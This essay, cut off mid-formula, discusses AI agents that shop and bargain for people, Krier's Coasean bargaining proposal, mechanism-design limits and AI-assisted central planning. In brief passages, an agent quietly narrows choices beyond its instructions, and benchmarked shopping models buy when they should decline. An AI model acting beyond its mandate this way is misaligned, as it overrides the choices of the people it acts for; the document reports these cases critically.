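# AI agents that trade for people, as a middle path between markets and central planning

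## What it means for an AI agent to trade for someone

A personal trading agent is an AI system that searches, negotiates and transacts for one person, using that person's money or goods. Economists call that person the agent's principal, meaning someone who has another party act on their behalf. Some economists and technologists propose that everyone have such an agent. Exchange would stay decentralized, because people would still own their things and spend their own budgets, but software would do much of the comparing, haggling and choosing. The idea falls between the ordinary market, in which people choose for themselves, and central planning, in which one authority decides what an economy produces and who receives it.

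### One pair of sneakers, bought three ways

Someone buying sneakers as a gift looks through a few shops, picks a pair and pays. In November 2026 Reuters gave that job to Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched in September, and described the outcome in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026). The reporters gave Muse a $200 budget for gifts for five fictional relatives. To stay within budget, Muse limited the sneakers to $60 and suggested only Skechers. It suggested Nike and Adidas after the reporters prompted it to raise the limit, although both brands sell many shoes for less than $60. Muse asked for approval before buying anything, then paid Dick's Sporting Goods $68 for a pair of Nikes and arranged delivery.

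If a planning authority replaced the shop, it would own the stock of shoes and keep a file on each household with sizes, ages and the date of the last pair. It would use the file to work out who is due for new shoes, then send them. The household wouldn't have to do anything, but it also wouldn't have $68 that it could spend on something else.

| | A person buys | An agent buys | A planner assigns |
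|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the goods or budget? | The buyer owns the money, the shop owns the shoes | The same | The authority, until it hands the shoes over |
| Who holds the information about wants? | The buyer, who may never put it into words | The buyer, and the agent as far as it has asked or guessed | The authority, from its files |
| Who makes the decision? | The buyer | The agent, as far as the buyer has authorized it | The authority |
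| Who can refuse? | The buyer and the shop | The buyer and the shop, though the buyer's chance may come late | The household can leave the shoes in the box, but cannot spend their value elsewhere |

An agent's purchase matches an ordinary purchase on ownership and comes close on refusal. It moves some way towards the planner's allocation on information and decision, because something other than the buyer holds a description of what the buyer wants and acts on it. The planner's column shows the pure case of planning. Households would keep part of the decision if the authority issued spendable points and let them pick their own shoes.

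Sellers can refuse an agent without refusing its principal. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from its site, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). United Airlines and Delta have also banned shopping agents (Engadget, 2026, *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts*). Someone whose agent Amazon blocks can still spend their money there by buying from the site directly, though their agent has become less useful.

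### How much the agent may decide

Saying that an agent "buys" a gift can mean anything from filling in the checkout form to choosing the gift. An agent's mandate is what its principal has authorized it to do, and it helps to distinguish three kinds.

Under an approval mandate, the agent proposes each deal and the person must approve it, so doing nothing counts as refusal. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced on 13 November in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), works this way. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then authorizes the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, called a token, so that neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. But approval covers only the final proposal. The Reuters reporters approved every purchase,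 yet Muse set a $60 limit for sneakers on its own, which determined what they saw first.

Under a bounded mandate, the person sets limits in advance, the agent closes any deal that falls within them, and the person can cancel. A deal therefore goes through if the person does nothing, which reverses the default under an approval mandate. Shoppers can tell Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, to purchase a T-shirt "when it's $15 or less"; the software checks the price regularly and charges the default payment method when the price meets that limit. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, which tested the feature under the assistant's earlier name, reports that the fine print gives buyers 24 hours to cancel before the item ships. According to TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*, users give Google's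 Gemini an item, a maximum price and a list of shops, and to change the instruction they have to cancel it and write a new one.

Under an open mandate, the agent acts alone on preferences it has learned, without the principal naming an item or agreeing to a price. It might infer from a calendar and a few old orders that a nephew needs sneakers, and send him some. The principal can then return the shoes or dismiss the agent, but cannot object before the purchase. OpenAI's announced plans do not go this far. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports that the company intends to add controls for spending limits, product categories and time periods, all of which belong to a bounded mandate.

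Which mandate makes sense depends on the trade. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues compare the two sides of a house sale. A seller mostly trades speed against price, and can explain that to an agent in a sentence. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building and much else, and small errors in conveying these preferences can add up. An agent also has to learn when to act by itself and when to consult its principal, an ability that Shahidi and colleagues call meta-rationality. Without it, a principal who gives an open mandate takes the risk that the agent will guess wrong.

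### Transaction costs, scattered knowledge and the calculation debate

The hopes for trading agents start from transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing a deal. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs explain why firms exist: where it is cheaper to give an employee an order than to negotiate a contract for every task, people organize work inside a company. In 1960 he applied the idea to side effects, using the case of a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Suppose running the machines is worth $100 a week to the confectioner and quiet is worth $150 to the doctor. If the law lets the confectioner make noise, the doctor can pay him something between those two sums to stop. If the law gives the doctor a right to quiet, the confectioner cannot offer enough to buy it. The machines stop in both cases, and the entitlement,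 the legal starting point of the bargain, determines only whether the doctor has to pay. Economists call such private settlements Coasean bargaining. The result depends on low transaction costs, and a thousand neighbours of an airport cannot practically negotiate a deal. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low marginal cost, and the AI policy researcher Séb Krier has proposed agents that would bargain in this way for everyone.

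The classic reason for leaving such choices to the people concerned is the knowledge problem, which the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek described in a 1945 essay. He argued that the knowledge needed to allocate resources is scattered among everyone in an economy. Much of it concerns passing local facts, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty, and no office could collect it in time. Prices let people respond to such facts without knowing them. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises and users everywhere economize on it. Agents complicate this because their purchases reflect only what they have understood of their principals' wants. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) calls such an agent a "proxy consumer" and gives the conditions under which agents' errors would leave prices undisturbed. The market must be large enough that no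 single buyer moves the price much, and the agents' mistakes must be independent of one another and average out to zero. If many agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces, or if a third party manipulates them, prices may no longer reflect what people want.

Hayek's essay grew out of an older quarrel, the socialist calculation debate, which Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, opened in 1920. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) lays out his argument. Without private ownership of machines, land and materials, there is no market for them, and without a market they have no prices that reflect how scarce they are. Without such prices, nobody can work out which of the many technically possible projects should get the resources. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error.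 In the American economist Robert Heilbroner's retelling, the board needs only to watch its warehouses, cutting a price when stocks pile up and raising it when they run down. Abba Lerner, who argued along similar lines, proposed that state managers expand output until the price just covered the cost of one more unit. Households in Lange's scheme would still have chosen and bought their own shoes, so planning production need not mean assigning goods to people. Hayek objected that the managers would not know their lowest possible costs, because producers discover those by competing.

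Heilbroner recalled that when he was a student, economists thought Lange had won the debate over central planning. In 1990, with the Soviet economy failing, he wrote that Mises had been right. Some scholars have reopened the debate, and Boettke and colleagues, who side with Mises, cite the growth of computing power as one reason. AI has since given supporters of planning new arguments.

### What agents can buy and pay for in late 2026

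Agents already spend real money, mostly on ordinary retail goods. Meta's Muse buys from partner retailers through custom software connections, and a deal with Shopify is meant to let it check out at online stores that use Shopify (TechCentral.ie, *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*). In the United States, Gemini can phone businesses in all but five states and pay by card through Visa and Mastercard tokens (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). Mastercard's tool for agent payments, Agent Pay, also covers government services, including parking tickets (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents are shopping like never before*). Elsewhere, much of the activity is still in trials. Visa has run three pilots in Brazil, including one in which an agent helped an entrepreneur choose and buy a card terminal (ABC Color, 2026, *América Latina se pone a prueba para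 las compras confiables*).

Payment firms have begun to build the agent's mandate into the payment itself. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, written for an earlier checkout scheme, describes a token that works once, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry date. An agent that misread its instructions could not use the token to spend more than that maximum. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes how Mastercard and the payments company Ant International had an agent buy a cup of coffee on instructions that the customer had recorded beforehand, with a record of the authorization for the merchant to check. These controls limit how much an agent can spend, and sometimes on what, but the agent can still make a bad purchase within those limits.

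The evidence on that point is mixed. In the Reuters test, Muse hit a dead end 11 times while trying to complete purchases. It bought five items, of which two arrived by the deadline, two arrived a day later and one had not arrived by publication. Visa has tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks in which the model had to find out the customer's needs through conversation and decline to buy if nothing fitted. The models passed 57.2% of attempts, and they passed all three tries at the same scenario only 34.2% of the time, according to The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents*. The model made a purchase anyway in 54% of the failed runs, or a little under a quarter of all runs. A watchful customer might have stopped some of those purchases under an approval mandate, but they would have gone through under an open one. Visa hopes to carry agents' payments and so wants them to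 shop well, which makes the poor results it reported easier to believe.

Volumes remain small. Mastercard's head of product spoke to Roberts of "a bit of a turning point" in October, but The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that on the company's third-quarter earnings call, its chief executive said the market was in its "early days" and the numbers were not yet significant. The software company Salesforce finds that 8% of US shoppers use agents for purchases. Global Payments puts the share in China who have used them at 39%, though the two companies' figures are only loosely comparable. Negotiation, which matters most to the Coasean argument, hardly appears in these accounts. TechCentral.ie lists it among the things Muse can do, but nearly all the purchases that reporters and payment companies describe are at the seller's posted price.

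### Two questions

Whether agents offer a real middle path depends first on whether people would accept them more readily than they would accept a planner. Existing surveys answer only part of that question. Morning Consult, polling for Visa in five Latin American countries, found that 80% to 85% of adults would let an agent compare prices, but only 39% to 52% would let it complete and pay for a purchase. In the United States, Visa found that 23% of consumers trust AI to handle payments. People are evidently more willing to let an agent advise them than act for them. But the reported answers cover only shopping agents, so they don't show whether someone who dislikes the thought of an agent with a credit card would dislike a planning authority more or less.

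The other question is whether trade by agents is still free exchange, in which people can trade what they own, with whom they choose, on terms they accept, or refuse to trade. A purchase under an approval mandate fits that description fairly well. Under an open mandate, the principal still owns the money, but the agent picks the seller and agrees to the terms. Theories of freedom differ on whether a general permission given months earlier counts as choosing the seller and accepting the terms.

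## The case for agents that bargain for everyone

The idea of letting software trade is older than today's shopping agents. In 1988 Mark Miller of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center and Eric Drexler of MIT published three papers on running computers as markets. They observed that an operating system works much like a planning office. A common kind of scheduler gives every process the same turn on the processor, regardless of what its work is worth, so a program can take more than its share by splitting into more processes. *Markets and Computation* describes a system in which processor time and storage have owners who charge for them. Programs pay these charges and pass the cost on to the programs they serve, and the user ultimately pays.

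*Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) set out the first rules of trade. Programs bid for processor time at auction, and a bid can rise automatically until it wins. Programs also pay rent for storage, and a program is removed if nobody will pay to keep it. Prices guide choices that a designer would otherwise have to fix in advance. When memory becomes expensive, for instance, a program can save money by deleting stored results and computing them again.

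Most programs are too simple to haggle, so Miller and Drexler proposed "business agents", specialized programs to choose suppliers, set prices and negotiate for others. Many simple programs could share one agent and split its cost. An unknown agent could earn trust by posting a cash bond that it would lose if it performed badly. As evidence that traders need little intelligence, Miller and Drexler cited laboratory experiments with double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices. People who could communicate only through bids and acceptances, and who knew nothing about one another's preferences, quickly reached the prices that theory predicts. The researcher Spencer Star got comparable efficiency from software traders that followed simple rules. However, the traders in these markets exchanged standard tokens, not goods like a house or a quiet street.

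Miller and Drexler accepted Coase's point that very small transactions cost more to negotiate than they are worth, so they did not want to put a price on everything and expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". They also thought computers had an advantage over human economies, because programs need not impose pollution or other side effects on anyone who hasn't consented. Later proponents want agents to deal with those side effects.

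### Markets that were too laborious to run

By reducing the work of searching and negotiating, AI agents would speed up existing markets. Shahidi and colleagues argue that they would also make it practical to run markets that economists designed long ago but that people have found too much work to use. Their main example is a matching procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each job seeker applies to their first-choice employer. Each employer holds on to its best applicant so far and rejects the others, who then apply to the next employer on their lists. This continues until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they have. The job seekers also have no reason to misstate their rankings, because a false list can never get them a better job than an honest one.

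The procedure needs complete rankings, but nobody wants to rank several thousand vacancies. Platforms such as Upwork and Tinder therefore use recommendations instead, which tend to show everyone the same favourites. An agent could infer a ranking from its principal's behaviour, or from a paragraph about what the principal likes. For example, it might notice that a home buyer spends longer on listings for houses with large windows near parks, and ask whether light and greenery matter.

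Agents can also bargain for much longer than people are willing to. A person soon tires of negotiating a holiday rental, but an agent could start in January 2026 on a house for the summer of 2027 and talk to many owners at once. Agents could also ask questions that people find awkward. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will infer. If both sides agree beforehand that every applicant's agent will ask every lawful question, asking no longer reveals anything about the applicant. Shahidi and colleagues don't promise that markets will work better overall, since agents that make applying effortless could, for example, overwhelm employers with applications.

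### Krier's proposal

Krier makes the most ambitious case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He works at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that governments regulate noise, fumes and building because transaction costs rule out private deals among the people affected. Officials then write one rule for everybody without knowing what each person objects to or how strongly. If agents lowered transaction costs enough to make private deals practical, much of the reason for a single rule would disappear.

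Krier's first example is a delivery truck. A family with an asthmatic child has an agent that has learned how strongly they object to diesel fumes, and it broadcasts a price for driving down their street. The truck's agent adds up the households' prices and compares the total with the cost of another route. Suppose forty households ask 5 cents each and a detour would cost $3. The truck pays $2 and drives through. If the families with asthmatic children ask for another $2 between them, the total rises to $4 and the truck takes the detour. When a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, the other agents lower their prices to clear the road for her. Krier would also let taxis pay to cut through residential streets in London that are closed to through traffic. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), uses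 the truck example too, and explains that nobody makes such deals now because no one will draft a contract over two pence of pollution.

A new building is harder, because in Krier's scheme every homeowner has to agree to the developer's price, and any one of them can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier's remedy is a voluntary bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software turns these minimums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, the owners receive what Krier calls the "common clearing price". He claims that this makes honesty the best strategy. Exaggerating may prevent the sale, and it does not raise the owner's payment if the sale goes through.

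Krier adds a fee for people who still name absurd prices. It follows an idea from the economist Arnold Harberger, that owners should declare what their property is worth and pay tax on that figure. Someone who values a house at $10 million to block a development would owe tax on $10 million. A group that vetoes a project would also have to compensate everyone the veto harms, such as people who would have paid lower rents. Each of them loses too little to make a planning meeting worth attending, but their agents could add up the losses and present the total.

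Combining many people's small stakes could also protect them against large firms. Krier imagines a factory owner who wants to increase emissions and ten thousand residents whose agents immediately form a coalition and name a single price for accepting them. At present, he writes, a polluter is more likely to get away with building something monstrous in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even when it would do more harm in the favela. With such agents, a billionaire who wanted a public beach for a private party would have to make a public offer to everyone he would shut out.

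None of this works for people without an agent. Krier suggests that governments or charities pay for basic agents, much as they pay for public defenders, perhaps through vouchers like those Sweden uses for schools. The vouchers would be generous for legal matters, healthcare and democratic decisions, but would not cover parking disputes. Krier notes that an official who decides which needs are essential is doing central planning on a small scale, so he also considers giving everyone computing credits to spend as they like. Even if vouchers gave everyone an agent, richer people might still have better ones.

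The state would do less than it does now, but Krier insists that it must not disappear. If the trucking company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to make it pay. The state would also define property and contract, and forbid acts that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen. Krier acknowledges the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that no court stands above the state, so rulers can promise to respect people's agreements and later break that promise. In reply, Krier proposes public records and automated audits, which would make a broken promise easier to see and more politically damaging but wouldn't make the promise enforceable.

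### Does the bargaining club reward honesty?

Krier does not say how the club sets its common price. The obvious rule is to pay everyone the highest minimum any owner states, since a lower common payment would be below at least one owner's minimum. Suppose three owners, Ana, Ben and Cleo, would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. If all of them are honest, each receives $30,000 and the developer pays $90,000. If Cleo instead stated $33,000, the total would rise to $99,000. Whether the sale would still go through depends on the most the developer would pay, which the owners do not know.

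| The developer's limit | All three are honest | Cleo states $33,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Sale at $90,000 | Sale at $99,000, and Cleo gains $3,000 |
| $95,000 | Sale at $90,000 | No sale |
| $70,000 | No sale, although $60,000 would cover what the owners need | No sale |

Krier's claim holds for small exaggerations by Ana and Ben. Ana could state $15,000 instead of $10,000 and nothing would change. The claim fails for Cleo, because her figure sets the price. She also does not face the risk that Krier relies on to keep her honest, because an honest statement earns her exactly her minimum. She is therefore no worse off when her lie prevents the sale at $95,000, but Ana and Ben lose gains of $20,000 and $10,000. If the developer can pay only $70,000, the club fails even with honest statements, because it has to pay Ana and Ben as much as Cleo.

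Other rules have other faults. The club could pay each owner the amount they stated. Honest owners would then cost the developer only $60,000, but all three would have a reason to exaggerate. The club could instead pay each owner the most they could have claimed without preventing the sale, which is the developer's limit minus what the other two stated. With a limit of $100,000, Ana would get $50,000, Ben $60,000 and Cleo $70,000. No owner can gain by lying under this rule, but the payments total $180,000, so someone else would have to supply the $80,000 above the developer's limit.

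Cleo can also decline to join, since the club is voluntary and bargains only for its members. If Ana and Ben form a club without her, they settle for $20,000 each, and she can ask the developer for anything up to the remaining $60,000.

The fee on overstated claims would restrain Cleo only at the right rate. Suppose owners pay 5% of their claims each year. Adding $1,000 to a claim then costs $50 a year and brings in $1,000 if the house sells that year at the owner's price. An owner who puts the chance of such a sale above 5% still gains by overstating a little. An owner who puts it below 5% saves money by understating, but may have to sell for too little if the claim is binding. The fee would discourage a $10 million claim on an ordinary house, which is Krier's main concern, but could easily fail to deter a modest lie like Cleo's.

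### What cheap negotiation leaves hidden

Better software could not find a rule that avoids all these faults. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for the simplest case, one seller and one buyer. Each knows only their own value for the thing, and neither can be sure beforehand that a trade would benefit both. If the two take part voluntarily, look after their own interests and receive no outside money, no procedure can bring about every trade worth making. A seller who would accept $40 can always behave like one who needs $50. To make honesty worthwhile, a procedure must give that seller as much as pretending would, and do the same for the buyer. The gain from the trade is often too small to provide both amounts.

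The loss can be moderate. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, the best possible procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. It still captures about 84% of the gain that perfectly informed traders would achieve.

Large groups do much worse. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when every member of a group can refuse, the chance of carrying out a worthwhile project can shrink towards zero as the group grows. Suppose a thousand owners have minimum prices spread evenly between $0 and $30,000, and a developer can pay $20,000 each. The average minimum is $15,000, so the project is almost certainly worth doing. But with a thousand owners, one person's statement hardly ever decides whether the sale goes ahead, so each owner can exaggerate with little risk of losing it.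 To stop them from exaggerating, the developer would have to pay everyone about $30,000, which is more than it can afford. Krier's coalition of ten thousand residents could run into this problem however quickly it formed.

Both theorems hold even when people can exchange messages for free, so agents that negotiate for free could bring real bargaining up to the limits the theorems describe, but not beyond them. A loyal agent that knows its principal's minimum has every reason to hide it from the other side. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information for this purpose.

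Making negotiation easier may even hide how much people care about the outcome. In a comment at the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, a reader argued that some friction is useful because overcoming it shows what people really want. A council learns much more about whether a resident minds a building when she gives up three evenings to attend planning hearings than when her agent files an objection in a second.

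### How the proponents can reply

Krier treats Coase's result as a benchmark that helps people find the obstacles to a deal, and he doesn't claim that agents would remove all of them. Agents should be compared with how people settle such disputes now. A planning committee doesn't know Cleo's minimum either. It hears from residents who exaggerate and developers who claim to be short of money, and it can overrule them all without finding out what the building was worth to anyone. The theorems apply only where people may refuse, so they don't constrain a committee that can compel people, but compulsion doesn't supply the missing information. If agents captured something like 84% of the possible gain in disputes where no deal happens today, that would be a large improvement.

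Competition also weakens the incentive to lie. A truck can usually choose among several streets, so residents who overstate their price lose the fee to another street. This is closer to the double auctions that impressed Miller and Drexler, where many traders dealt in the same thing and no one had much power over the price. Cleo does have that power, because the developer needs her particular plot. Agents are therefore more likely to succeed with deliveries, parking and electricity use than with a building site that needs every neighbour's consent.

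Neighbours might also agree on the rules before they know their own interests. Both theorems assume that people already know how much they mind when they decide whether to take part. Someone who joins a club years before any developer arrives can't tell whether they will be in Ana's position or Cleo's. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet described payments that, under standard assumptions, give members of such a group reason to be honest and need no outside money. But Cleo could not leave after discovering how much she hates the building.

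New technology might make that early promise easier to keep. ARIA wants agents to be able to inspect one another's code, bind themselves verifiably to a future action and prove that they have deleted what they were told. A buyer's and a seller's agents could then disclose their limits to a sealed program that computes a price and deletes everything else. A club could go further and admit only agents whose code demonstrably reports each owner's minimum exactly as the agent has learned it. This is the best answer to the theorems, because they assume that Cleo controls what the club is told, and she no longer would. But while inspection can show that an agent reported what it had learned, it cannot show that Cleo behaved naturally while her agent was learning. She has reason to complain loudly about building work if she expects the complaints to raise her payment.

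So far this is a research plan. ARIA intends to hold open competitions in which agents score points for completing a task and for respecting their users' security policies, while rival teams try to make them fail. It leaves the rest of the industry to make agents faithful, and expects to make progress on secure dealings even with agents it calls "stupid" and "misaligned". The agency has also paid for a short exploratory project directly relevant to the club. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro explains that his team studied whether agents that don't trust one another can design, negotiate and follow such rules themselves.

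### Who starts with the right

Each of these bargains assumes that someone already holds a right, which determines whether the truck's operator pays the households or they pay the operator to stay away. The confectioner in Coase's example stopped his machines no matter who held the right, because quiet was worth the same to the doctor either way.

For poor people, the outcome often does depend on who holds the right. Suppose a detour costs a trucking company $30 a day. The families on a poor street would not take less than $50 a day to breathe the fumes, so if they have the right to keep the truck out, it goes round. If the company has the right to drive through, the families must pay at least $30 a day to stop it, but together they can spare only $20, so the truck drives through. The harm to the children's lungs and the cost of the detour are the same in both cases, and cheaper negotiation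 would not change the outcome in either.

Poverty can distort the bargain even for people who own the right. Krier gives the example of a farmer who sells a rich factory the right to pollute because he urgently needs cash. People also tend to ask much more to give up something they have than they would pay to acquire it, which psychologists call the endowment effect, so rights tend to stay with whoever the law first gave them to. An agent could correct for this effect or represent it faithfully, and Krier leaves open which it should do. The choice matters because the families' $50 might reflect partly the endowment effect and partly asthma.

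One response is to let people bid with something other than money. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, expect agents to end up trading in the ordinary economy unless somebody designs a market for them. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they suggest partly separate markets, possibly with their own currency, so that a crash among agents would be less likely to spread to the ordinary economy. Two agents might try to book the same holiday flat for the same week. One could give way in return for agent currency, then spend it on something its principal cares about more.

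For fairness, Tomašev and colleagues turn to an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of currency, and the agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and places at the front of a queue. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, which means that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Because budgets are equal, each person could have afforded what anyone else bought at the auction's final prices, but chose something different. On the poor street, equal budgets would let a family's bid reflect how much it minds the fumes rather than how much it earns.

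The scheme has limits, several of which Tomašev and colleagues point out. A more capable agent may get more out of the same budget, and people without agents cannot bid. If users can exchange agent currency for ordinary money, rich people could buy more of it unless regulators stopped them. The auction also mostly covers resources that agents need for their work, so it does not settle who should own the air over a street.

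Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", markets that reward agents for contributing to a shared goal such as limiting climate change. They cite critics who say that such missions favour top-down direction, pick winners and accidentally harm other goals. Agents in a mission economy would work out the methods through trade, but some authority would have to choose the mission and decide what counts as progress. In that respect, a mission economy is closer to central planning than Krier's street is.

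Krier would settle entitlements through politics. He calls the decision about who starts with which right "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", and says agents can't make it for anyone. He would begin with the rights that centuries of court decisions have established and leave changes to democratic government. He finds existing democracies slow and captured by special interests, and hopes that agents could improve them by learning what citizens think and deliberating on their behalf between elections. He wouldn't keep every right open to renegotiation, because people don't invest in property whose terms change every week.

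This answer is reasonable, but it leaves more for politics to decide than the examples suggest. The bargaining club's rule that homeowners must compensate everyone who loses by their veto changes the entitlement itself, because people who have to pay to refuse no longer fully own the right to refuse. Somebody would also have to decide which disputes go to the highest bidder and which go to a vote. Krier wants bidding for commercial matters such as delivery routes, and equal votes for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. Yet he calls the dispute over the ugly building, which is also about the character of a neighbourhood, "a simple matter of economics" and lets the developer's money settle it.

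## The case that AI makes central planning workable

Krier would still leave some decisions to a public authority, but supporters of central planning would give it much more to do. They argue that if planners can use software to find out what people want and work out how to produce it, the authority can allocate the goods itself and nobody needs to bargain.

### From trial and error to equations

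Two Italian economists, Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone, showed that the right prices for a socialist economy are the solution to a large set of simultaneous equations. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve so many equations at once. The planning board Lange proposed in the 1930s would avoid the equations by finding prices through trial and error, adjusting them as it watched its warehouses. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that the objection no longer needed such an elaborate answer. "So what's the trouble?" he asked, since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

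Lange regarded the market as a computer too, but an old and slow one. It tests prices by having people trade at them, so people suffer from its errors. After a year of high prices, for example, farmers may plant too much and drive the price down, then plant too little and drive it up again. Each wrong price also makes some people richer and others poorer. An electronic computer can try out thousands of prices before anyone buys or sells at them.

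The socialist countries of Lange's time already distributed most consumer goods through markets, and he thought a computer should forecast sales there and be checked against actual sales. He also accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer. He gave the computer its largest role in long-term investment, because investment changes the conditions that determine today's prices. For example, the television industry created the demand for television sets, so no earlier price could have guided the decision to build it. Planners would choose an aim, such as the fastest growth of national income, and compute "shadow prices", which measure how much one more unit of steel or labour would contribute to that aim.

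Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, estimated how long the calculations for planning a whole economy would take. They would value each product by the hours of work needed to make it, including the work that went into its materials. The calculation is circular, because making steel takes coal and mining coal takes steel. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 5 hours of direct work and a tonne of coal, while a tonne of coal takes 2 hours of direct work and a tenth of a tonne of steel. A planner can start with the direct hours, 5 and 2, and add the hours for materials at those figures, which gives 7 hours for steel and 2.5 for coal. Adding materials to the direct hours again, this time at the new figures, gives 7.5 and 2.7, and the estimates soon settle at about 7.8 and 2.8. Similar arithmetic shows how much steel and coal the economy must make in total to deliver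 a given list of finished goods.

The Soviet economy had about 10 million distinct products. An exact solution by the standard method would have taken a supercomputer of the mid-1980s about 1.5 million years. Twenty rounds of estimation would have taken about three years. But most products use only a few others directly, and a program can skip the rest. Assuming an average of 100 direct inputs per product, Cottrell and Cockshott got the time down to 17 minutes.

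Households would still choose what to consume. Workers would receive certificates for the hours they worked and could spend them on consumer goods, but not on machines or on hiring other people. If shoppers were willing to spend more hours' worth of certificates on a good than it took to make, planners would make more of it.

The 17 minutes don't include collecting the data. For that, Cottrell and Cockshott proposed a network of cheap personal computers, with each enterprise keeping a spreadsheet that describes how it produces things. Hayek's objection applies to those spreadsheets, because somebody has to know what to enter and have a reason to enter it honestly.

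Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, is sympathetic to planning and agrees that computing power is no longer the obstacle, but he worries that the planner's equations include only products that already exist. A planner who faithfully used 2023 data would have built "a perfect 2023 economy" by 2030, and would then have to copy what market economies had invented in the meantime. Targets also encourage cheating. A factory ordered to bake 100 loaves can bake bad ones, and more detailed instructions lead to more sophisticated cheating and a larger bureaucracy.

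### How far AI answers Hayek

Machine learning improves on the spreadsheets because it can pick up patterns that nobody has entered. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) suggests forecasting demand with standard learning models and people's own predictions, which should work where habits change slowly. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (Project Syndicate, 2023), Acemoglu asked whether AI's ability to absorb and interpret so much information could make planning more efficient than markets.

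Acemoglu doubts that AI can make central planning workable, for two reasons. First, Hayek was concerned mainly with adapting to change, which requires people to create information that no dataset yet contains. Second, an authority that knows enough may still use its knowledge badly. Acemoglu points out that Stalin knew enough about Ukrainian grain in the early 1930s, and used that knowledge to take as much as possible while five million people starved. He thinks the market itself poses a more serious challenge to Hayek, because a few companies might come to supply most people's information through the same AI models.

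Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, concede more to the planners, though they also oppose planning. They think AI seriously undermines the arguments of Mises and Hayek, and acknowledge that markets waste a great deal. Around 40% of new consumer products fail, and about half of new American businesses close within five years. They credit markets with shutting down failures quickly. Under their proposed test, an AI system can plan an economy if it gives people incentives indistinguishable from those that prices give.

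Gmeiner and Harper expect AI to fail this test because its data would be unreliable. A small error about one material spreads to everything made from it, and local managers have reasons to falsify data, such as getting more resources or keeping unneeded staff. Gmeiner and Harper compare these managers to motorists who put a mannequin in the passenger seat to use the carpool lane. A system that checks compliance with a plan would also treat anyone trying something new as an anomaly, and officials may stop the work before the inventor can show that the idea works.

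Some AI developers share these doubts. The blogger DBx (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the AI company Thinking Machines argues that gathering what people know from their work would be just as hard for a central AI as for Hayek's planners.

### When headquarters can learn what the manager knows

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) presents a model whose central question is whether knowledge can be moved. One of its examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. The three parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and they divide the proceeds according to what each can contribute. A manager who owns her café can fall back on it if talks with headquarters fail, which gets her a larger share and gives her more reason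 to make the effort. If headquarters owns both cafés, she loses that fallback, but headquarters can coordinate the two, which may make everyone's effort more productive.

Local ownership produces more as long as local knowledge stays in the managers' heads. The buildings are worth nothing to headquarters without that knowledge, so under central ownership managers lose their incentive and nobody else gains one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can transfer the knowledge by extracting it from sales records, transcripts and sensor data. Headquarters can now learn from detailed sales data what Hayek's shopkeeper knew, such as which customer loved peppermint ice cream.

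When knowledge can move in this way, the result depends on two quantities. The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is the number of times more that a little extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share of the yield that a manager could achieve with her café but without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1. Central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

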